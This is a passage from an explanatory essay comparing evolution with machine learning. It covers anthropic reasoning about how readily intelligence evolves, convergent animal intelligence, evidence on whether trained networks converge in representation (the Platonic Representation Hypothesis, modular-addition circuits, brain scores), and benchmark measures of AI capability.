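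Natural selection resembles Picbreeder in some of these respects. It has no final design to copy, it builds on what earlier generations happened to acquire, and lineages that vary in useful ways may outlast those that don't. Embryos also use largely the same genes to build the left and right sides of a body, which the genome's small size would encourage. But natural selection isn't guided by a breeder who prefers symmetry, and a brain's wiring depends on learning as well as genes. An elegant network that draws pictures is therefore weak evidence that evolved brains are elegant inside.

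It is just as uncertain how far the skull result applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, as though it used a separate method for each group. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method of adding or a larger number of separate ones, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

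Training on a single skull also puts little pressure on gradient descent to find symmetry, because memorising the two halves separately works well. A network that had to draw millions of different skulls would have much less to memorise if it learned once that faces are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues propose such experiments, and acknowledge that more examples might either unify the network or produce more fractures while improving its score.

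## What the history of life shows about how easily intelligence arises

No one can rerun half a billion years of natural selection, so the evidence on how readily it produces intelligence comes mostly from its single run on Earth. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew an optimistic conclusion from that history. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft, and he thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should make people just as confident of building intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning, because people would observe that evolution had produced human intelligence even if that outcome had been very unlikely.

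### Why human existence proves so little

If human-level intelligence evolved on only one of a million planets with life, that planet's inhabitants would study their past and find that evolution had produced them. The inhabitants of every planet would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on all million. Observers therefore can't tell from this finding alone whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to look.

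This is why human existence fits Shulman and Bostrom's Hard scenario, in which intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, as well as it fits their Non-hard one. For the same reason, our existence is doubtful evidence that the steps human intelligence depended on were likely, including the origin of life, complex cells and the first nervous systems.

Whether human existence is any evidence of how easily intelligence arises depends on how people should reason about the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails, and puts each of them alone in a numbered room. A woman who knows all this learns that she is in room 7 and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

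Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A random person is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has a 1% chance if it landed tails. Learning that she is in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

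The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so she starts by thinking tails is 100 times as likely. Learning her room number then exactly cancels this advantage, and she ends at even odds.

Under self-sampling, human existence doesn't change the odds that intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. Under self-indication, human existence favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many more observers. Against a factor that large, even biological evidence favouring the Hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

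The factor shrinks somewhat because the self-indication assumption counts only observers who see what we see, which is an old planet and no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would be in that position. The assumption therefore seems to favour intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years. Many people distrust it because it settles a question about biology using almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in such a world. For those who reject the assumption, the details of evolution matter a great deal in judging how easily intelligence arises.

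### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but they won't necessarily find it in other animals. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which human ancestors lacked. Suppose someone thinks echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, and considers the two equally likely. Under self-sampling, the fact that bats echolocate makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence outside the human line, such as an octopus's ability to solve puzzles, is evidence of the same kind, because humans would exist even without it.

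The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions octopuses that escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields.

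Crows and ravens are closer relatives of humans, but the ancestor they share with us, a lizard-like animal, lived about 320 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, which separated from the human line only about 100 million years ago, may rival the great apes in intelligence, though they inherited the same basic mammalian brain as apes.

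Natural selection produced flexible learning and tool use from simple nervous systems at least three times, in mammals, birds and octopuses. This is strong evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to something like a crow did not take extraordinary luck.

### How birds and mammals built their brains

These animals clearly converged in ability. It is harder to tell whether their brains also converged in mechanism, because birds and mammals might have inherited the same circuits from their common ancestor.

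A mammal's neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles reasoning, has six layers. Birds have no six-layered structure like it, and early anatomists concluded that most bird behavior was reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a region of the bird brain where cells are arranged in clusters, and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He inferred that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryonic brain, and inferred that they had evolved separately.

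Three papers in the journal *Science* took up the dispute in February 2025. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, studied how a circuit with three stations develops in chicks, mice and geckos. Neurons at the first station receive sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Neurons at the second combine the signals, and neurons at the third send the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected embryos with a marker that cells absorb when they copy their DNA, then checked where the marked neurons ended up.

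| | Mouse neocortex | Chick dorsal ventricular ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the embryo it grows from | Dorsal pallium | Ventral pallium, which in mammals forms mainly the amygdala and smell areas |
| Earliest neurons | Mostly in the deep layers | Those that receive the senses' signals |
| Latest neurons | Those that combine signals | Many stay outside the circuit |
| Stem cells needed for one circuit | One can make every excitatory type | At least two, in different places |

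Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mammalian order and another that forms in the bird's order.

Not everything in the brains of birds and mammals arose separately. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) recorded which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the forebrains of adult chickens. Nearly all the main types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. So did several types of excitatory neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons in other regions had diverged a good deal. The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the DNA that switches genes on in each type of cell, and also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar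 in birds and mammals.

So birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, using some inherited parts. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cannot rule out Karten's explanation, because the common ancestor might have had the circuit and its descendants might have changed how their embryos build it. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because no one has found such a circuit in amphibians or confirmed one in fish.

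The resemblance also has limits. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021), the combining neurons in birds send more feedback to the input neurons than they do in mammals, and the input neurons in the dorsal ventricular ridge connect directly to a region that helps choose movements. The circuit also can't be enough for high intelligence, because geckos have it too. The 2025 experiments are good evidence that one important part of the wiring converged, but they don't explain why crows are more intelligent than geckos.

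Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that there are a limited number of ways to make an intelligent vertebrate brain, but that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west". An octopus's brain has little in common with a human brain except that both consist of neurons, so its abilities are better evidence than a crow's that intelligence can arise by different mechanisms.

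### What the animals leave open

Octopuses and humans still inherited something from the same worm, and it might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. Eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all rely on a similar inheritance: light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of the worm may have made intelligence possible. Neurons are the obvious candidate, since nervous systems may have evolved only once, though some biologists suspect that comb jellies evolved theirs separately.

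Another possibility is that the brains of crows and octopuses are dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, whose algorithms don't extend easily to other tasks. An early type of nervous system might even prevent a better one from evolving, by filling the habitats where the better one could have started. If so, a planet could have plenty of clever animals and almost no chance of producing human-level intelligence.

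No second species has reached the human level. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first to do so may pre-empt the rest, since humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. Whether modern humans wiped out the Neanderthals is still debated, but if they did, they removed what may have been a second case, though a very closely related one. Pre-emption explains why there are no later rivals. The lack of earlier ones is also unsurprising, because the first species to succeed on any planet has no predecessor, and a species that had reached the human level earlier in the hundreds of millions of years available would probably have pre-empted humans.

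The step from clever animal to human may also owe much to culture, as Pope argues. If so, a crow's brain could be closer to a human one than the difference between crows' and humans' achievements suggests.

### Would evolution do it again?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old that contains many animals unlike any alive today. He thought an observer at the time could not have predicted which lineages would survive. In a replay, he argued, chance would preserve different ones, and human-like intelligence would probably not appear.

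Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of those fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. His *Life's Solution* (2003) collects cases of convergence, such as the camera-like eyes that octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately, to argue that evolution keeps arriving at the same few solutions. He thought that something like humans was almost inevitable once life had begun, though he suspected that life itself might be very rare.

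Gould was mostly concerned with which lineages survive, and Conway Morris with which abilities evolve, so much of what they wrote is compatible. A different set of survivors could still have evolved eyes and produced clever hunters. Gould and Conway Morris disagree about human-level intelligence. Conway Morris argues from abilities that evolved more than once, and he has no second example of human-level intelligence. The convergent cases support his view only up to the level of intelligence found in crows and octopuses.

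Biologists can actually replay evolution in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over between six and seven doublings, or generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample, which it can later revive. The bacteria live on a little glucose. The flasks also hold plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present.

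All twelve populations evolved to grow faster, often through mutations in the same genes, much as Conway Morris would expect. But only one population began to feed on citrate, after about 31,500 generations. In work reported in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived its ancestors and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples sometimes evolved the ability again. A mutation present by about generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability much easier to acquire.

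This seems to support Gould, since identical populations in identical conditions evolved differently because of a mutation whose later importance no one could have predicted. In 2016, however, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 separate strains that could use it, in as few as 12 generations. The ability was rare in Lenski's flasks partly because the daily routine gave poor early versions of it little chance to help the bacteria. Similarly, how often intelligence evolves may depend less on how hard it is to build than on whether its early stages help an animal survive, though neither experiment shows how often they do.

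### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution offers another way to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about half of the Sun's expected 10-billion-year lifetime to evolve. Biology and stellar physics have little to do with each other, so he saw no reason for the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically needs far less time, humans should have appeared when Earth was young. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do often produce it late in their habitable period. Humans did appear late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare.

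He supposed that evolution must pass a series of *hard steps*, each of which would on average take longer than the planet has. If there are *n* such steps and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any year, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the lucky planets that finish within their habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is

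(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

and on average they finish with *T* / (*n* + 1) to spare. With one hard step the average is half the period, which matches Carter's figures. Newer estimates give Earth a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion left. That is a fifth of the total, the average for four hard steps. Seven are still plausible, since 0.8⁷, or 21%, of lucky planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 50 steps, only about one in 70,000 would.

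The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks. A burglar has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost every burglar fails, but those who succeed spend about a quarter of an hour on each of the three hardest locks. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take them no longer. Similarly, the time a hard step took on Earth is almost no guide to how hard it was.

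The model limits where the hard steps can be. Suppose there were five and the last was human intelligence. The chance that another fell within the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated is then about 4 × 6 / 4,400, or 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in that period. But one could be enough to make human-level intelligence arbitrarily rare.

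In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have arisen only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known species, and if it had lived a billion years ago and gone extinct, no one would know that this step had happened more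 than once.

The first lineage to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from taking it, by occupying the available habitats or changing the planet. For instance, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of atmospheric oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed humans, and the slow rise of oxygen is a plausible candidate.

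A lack of oxygen explains why humans did not appear in the first 4 billion years, but not why they took another 400 million. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps still fits most of the facts about timing, and that fewer steps are needed if evolution spent part of the time waiting for the right conditions. We can't tell which view is right from the history of one planet. Mills and colleagues suggest looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, which would help show how easily photosynthesis evolves, but not how easily intelligence does.

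Most of the candidate steps matter little for the comparison with AI. Engineers don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell, so even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce them, that wouldn't make an intelligent machine harder to build.

### From one search to another

Shulman and Bostrom considered rerunning evolution on a computer, the most direct way to apply the evidence to machines. Simulating about 10²⁵ neurons, roughly the number in all the animals alive at one time, through a billion years of evolution would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip a lot of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Developers have instead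 relied on gradient descent, a different search method.

Natural selection produced mammals, birds and octopuses, all on one planet. They all have genes, neurons and bodies to feed, and they all learn during their lives. Their resemblance shows that natural selection often produces abilities like a crow's. It doesn't show that machine learning would produce the same abilities, because two search processes can each give consistent results that differ from the other's.

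The evidence applies to AI only if the animals converged because they faced similar problems. If memory, prediction and flexible learning help any creature that has to find hidden food and outwit rivals, they should also help a network trained on similarly varied problems. But if the animals converged because they all inherited neurons that happen to be good at learning, their history is no guide to what a transformer will do. Comparing birds with mammals can't separate these explanations, because they share so many types of cell. Octopuses are better evidence for the first explanation, because they share so little with birds and mammals, but they also inherited neurons, so the second is still possible.

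Even within this one search, animals with similar abilities live very differently. Crows often stay with a mate for years and raise their young together, while most octopuses live alone and many will eat smaller octopuses.

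## Whether trained networks come to resemble one another and the brain

Biologists can record only a small part of what happens in an octopus's brain while it solves a puzzle. In an artificial network, researchers can read the value of every unit at every step, so they can test directly whether different networks converge on the same mechanism.

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity the input produces, often a list of thousands of numbers. Two networks can learn the same features but have them in different positions in the list, so researchers usually compare which inputs produce similar activity in each network instead of comparing the lists directly.

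### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Pictures and text come from the same world, so networks that model either of them well should learn the same statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

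Most of the evidence relies on a measure called *mutual nearest neighbours*. For example, researchers could give an image network photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a goldfish and a bus, give a language model the captions, and find the two items each model places closest to the dog. These might be the wolf and the cat for the image network, because they look like dogs, and the cat and the goldfish for the language model, because people also keep them as pets. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the dog's score is 1/2. The overall score is the average across all the items and ranges from 0 to 1.

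Two unrelated networks will have some matches by chance, scoring *k*/(*n* − 1) on average with *n* items and *k* neighbours. That is 2/4 in this example, so an overall score of 1/2 would not be evidence of similarity. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, for which the chance level is just under 0.01. Better language models agreed more with image networks, but the scores only reached about 0.16. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

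"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks with one another. Those that did well on more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker networks did.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training narrows the options. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Third, a bias toward simplicity narrows the choice among solutions that fit the data equally well. The first cause applies the argument from shared subtasks to mechanism as well as ability. It assumes that few general algorithms exist, and Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge.

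### Neighbours and distances

Large networks can also look alike because of how researchers measure similarity, rather than because the networks represent the same world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give unrelated representations a score above zero, and that this score rises with the number of units in each layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, and counted only the agreement that exceeded what the shuffled data produced.

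Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

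*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours looks at small groups of items and ignores distances, while CKA looks at the whole collection and uses distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items using the shortest possible total length of links. The score is the share of the 1,023 links that two networks have in common.

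All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. infer that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. However, the two measures overlap, because the shortest set of links always connects each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total.

You et al. then took distances into account. They gave each shared neighbour or link only partial credit if the distance differed between the two networks, and they tightened this standard in steps. The table gives the share of the original score that remained.

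| Mismatch in length that reduces the credit to 37% | Neighbours | Links |
|---|---|---|
| One length 2.7 times the other | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| One length 11% greater | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| One length 1% greater | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last standard is so strict that a low figure is unsurprising. Larger models tended to agree more, but this tendency also weakened as the standard became stricter, which is more informative than the low figure.

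### Adding more pictures

Agreement about neighbours is also a limited measure, because two networks can agree for lack of alternatives when the collection is small. Among 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles to be near. Among millions, the image network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for ten neighbours between image networks and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection was enlarged to 15 million items. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

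When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between image and language networks held steady as the collection grew. So the two kinds of network form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Vague captions are only part of the reason, because lengthening them beyond about 100 to 250 words did not increase the agreement further.

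Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer followed the original trend. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not correspondingly closer to image networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the trend continues if the captions are good enough. Across 21 language models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.46 with closeness to an image network when the captions came from Wikipedia, and 0.66 when they were detailed descriptions that people had written for the purpose. Skill at mathematics was not significantly correlated with closeness, perhaps because mathematics has less to do with what things look like.

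With good captions, the best pairings of an image network with a language network scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their reply supports a trend in coarse agreement and doesn't challenge the result from 15 million items. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models appear closest to image networks.

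### Data, architecture and content

If networks agree because they learn the same facts from their data, they should agree most about things that appear often. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the noise. Errors shrink at the same rate when a pollster interviews more people, which suggests that the networks are all estimating the same thing.

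Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why neighbours match better than distances across networks. They treat a representation as a sum of attributes, so that "dog" might combine "animal", "pet" and "furry". Two networks may use the same attributes with different weights. Items that share many attributes will then be close together in both networks, though the exact distances will differ.

Architecture may also affect whether networks come to resemble one another. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. The predicting networks all had the same design but received their images through different pretrained image networks. Those whose image networks were transformers generally became more alike during training, while the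 one whose image network was a ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different. It also did worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may have stayed different partly because it had learned less. If the architecture is responsible, brains could differ even more, since a ResNet is much more like a transformer than a brain is.

Similar representations may also be about different things. Landau and Keren make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might mean "dog", in which case the system is wrong about the horse. Or it might mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the system is right both times. Measures of similarity use only correlations between patterns and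 pictures, which can't determine which of these the pattern means.

One answer is that the content of a pattern depends on its function, which comes from the system's history and from how the rest of the system uses the pattern. On that view, an animal and a captioning program could both place snakes close to lizards, but the animal would use its snake pattern to escape, while the program would use its own to choose a word. Landau and Keren accept that a trained network's patterns could acquire content through learning. They recommend finding out what that content is by tracing how the later parts of the network use the earlier ones.

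### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have done this kind of tracing in most detail for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Experiments often use 59 hours instead. The networks usually learn to place the numbers around a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this result as a robust regularity across many studies.

A network could then add the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. This is the *clock* algorithm. The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding the angles *x* and *y* means multiplying coordinates, as in

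cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A transformer can do this multiplication with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each input affects the processing of the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer whose attention they had fixed in advance. They concluded that it used a different method, the *pizza* algorithm, which doesn't require multiplying the inputs together. The algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face and doubles its angle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, 15° clockwise from 12. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1.

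The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

|cos((*x* − *y*)/2)|

When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, so the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Networks get round this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

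This weakness also helped to identify the algorithm. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the correct answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling step by trying every input, which shows that the network doubles the angle but not how it does so.

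McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms are versions of one strategy, although the earlier result seemed to show that a small change in design can lead gradient descent to a different algorithm, even on the same simple task. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each fact alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 satisfies both. Similarly, each circle in a network gives higher scores to a group of answers, and only the correct answer scores well on every circle. The number of circles grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock.

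Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared a "clock" network and a "pizza" network from the 2023 study and found that the early activity in both formed the same flat disc. They saw the same similarity in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and they argue that the clock algorithm as first described does not arise in practice. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut instead, though the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

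The two designs are still not identical. Zhong and colleagues' measurements distinguished them clearly, and McCracken and colleagues describe them as sharing an overall strategy but carrying it out differently. The networks therefore converge on a general mechanism but not on its details, as birds and bats did with wings. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case for convergence, because the task itself is circular and any efficient method is likely to use that. Most of what a language model does has no such simple structure, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

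### Comparisons with brains

All these networks learned by gradient descent. Their agreement shows that the data, the task and the training method limit what gradient descent produces, but not that evolution would produce the same thing. Testing whether it would requires comparing the networks with something that evolved, and apart from small artificial examples such as the Picbreeder networks, the only candidates are brains.

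The clearest resemblance is in the first stages of vision. Networks trained on photographs and animal visual systems both have units that respond to edges at a particular angle. Huh and colleagues think brains and networks resemble each other because both have to extract the structure of images and sounds efficiently. Edges are common in almost any scene, so edge detection is a good candidate for a mechanism that arises from the problem both systems have to solve.

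Language is harder to compare because no other animal has it. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used fMRI, a type of scan that tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Most of them worked as follows:

1. People read a text, listen to a story or watch a film in a scanner.
2. A model processes the same material, and the researchers record the activity of its units.
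3. The researchers find the weighted sum of the model's units that best predicts the activity at each place in the brain.
4. The correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity is the model's *brain score*.

A high brain score means that the model contains information that also affects the brain's activity. It does not show that the two use the same algorithm, because the weighted sum can include the parts of the model that help predict brain activity and leave out the rest. Even word length might predict some of a reader's brain activity.

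If capable systems all converge on one representation, larger models should have higher brain scores. Several studies in the review found that they do. In one, each tenfold increase in model size raised the score by about the same amount. But a larger model also has more units for the weighted sum to combine. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting words but no more like the brain.

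Evidence on broader training is mixed too. One study of 25 models found that training them to follow many kinds of instructions raised their brain scores by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit among models of the same size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence overall supports a link between scale and similarity to the brain, though scale doesn't fully explain the similarity. This conclusion is generous, because much of the apparent benefit of scale disappeared in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

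Very different models can also predict brain activity about equally well. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues published a comparison of 224 image networks with activity in the human visual cortex. Networks with different architectures and training objectives scored nearly the same, and the choice of training images made more difference. This could mean that many routes lead to a brain-like representation, or that the method is too flexible to tell a brain-like network from one that merely contains the right information. Gröger and colleagues cite work that points towards the second explanation. In that work, fits with very many units inflated the scores, and a different measure of similarity changed which models looked most like the brain.

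People may also have caused some of the resemblance. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may resemble human brains because they imitate what those brains produce. That similarity would be real, but it would not show that two independent searches had reached the same result. This objection applies less to image networks, although people took the photographs and often labeled them. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and may keep the most human-like designs.

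Finally, the people in the scanners had been learning for years, so their brains reflect the language they grew up with and what they had seen, as well as their genes. A high brain score might therefore show that gradient descent and a person's lifetime learning extract similar information from similar experience, which is the comparison Byrnes prefers. To show that natural selection produced the same representation, researchers would need to find it in brain circuits that form before an animal has had much chance to learn.

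## What the abilities of present AI models show

By the end of 2026, gradient descent had produced language models with very broad abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release that November, the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also helped engineers move software to new systems when they could not have done so otherwise, and it took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A single set of parameters now covers physics, circuit design and programming, whereas AlphaZero needed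 a separate network for each game.

### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken every test, and a test stops being useful once all the new models get nearly full marks. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets round this by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and choosing the values that best fit all the known results. A simple formula of this kind is

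expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model 10 points above it should score 73%. Two models that have never taken the same test can then have comparable scores, provided other models have taken both tests.

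Epoch AI wants the index to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks, so it compares the index to an IQ test. The main evidence for such an ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and it was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

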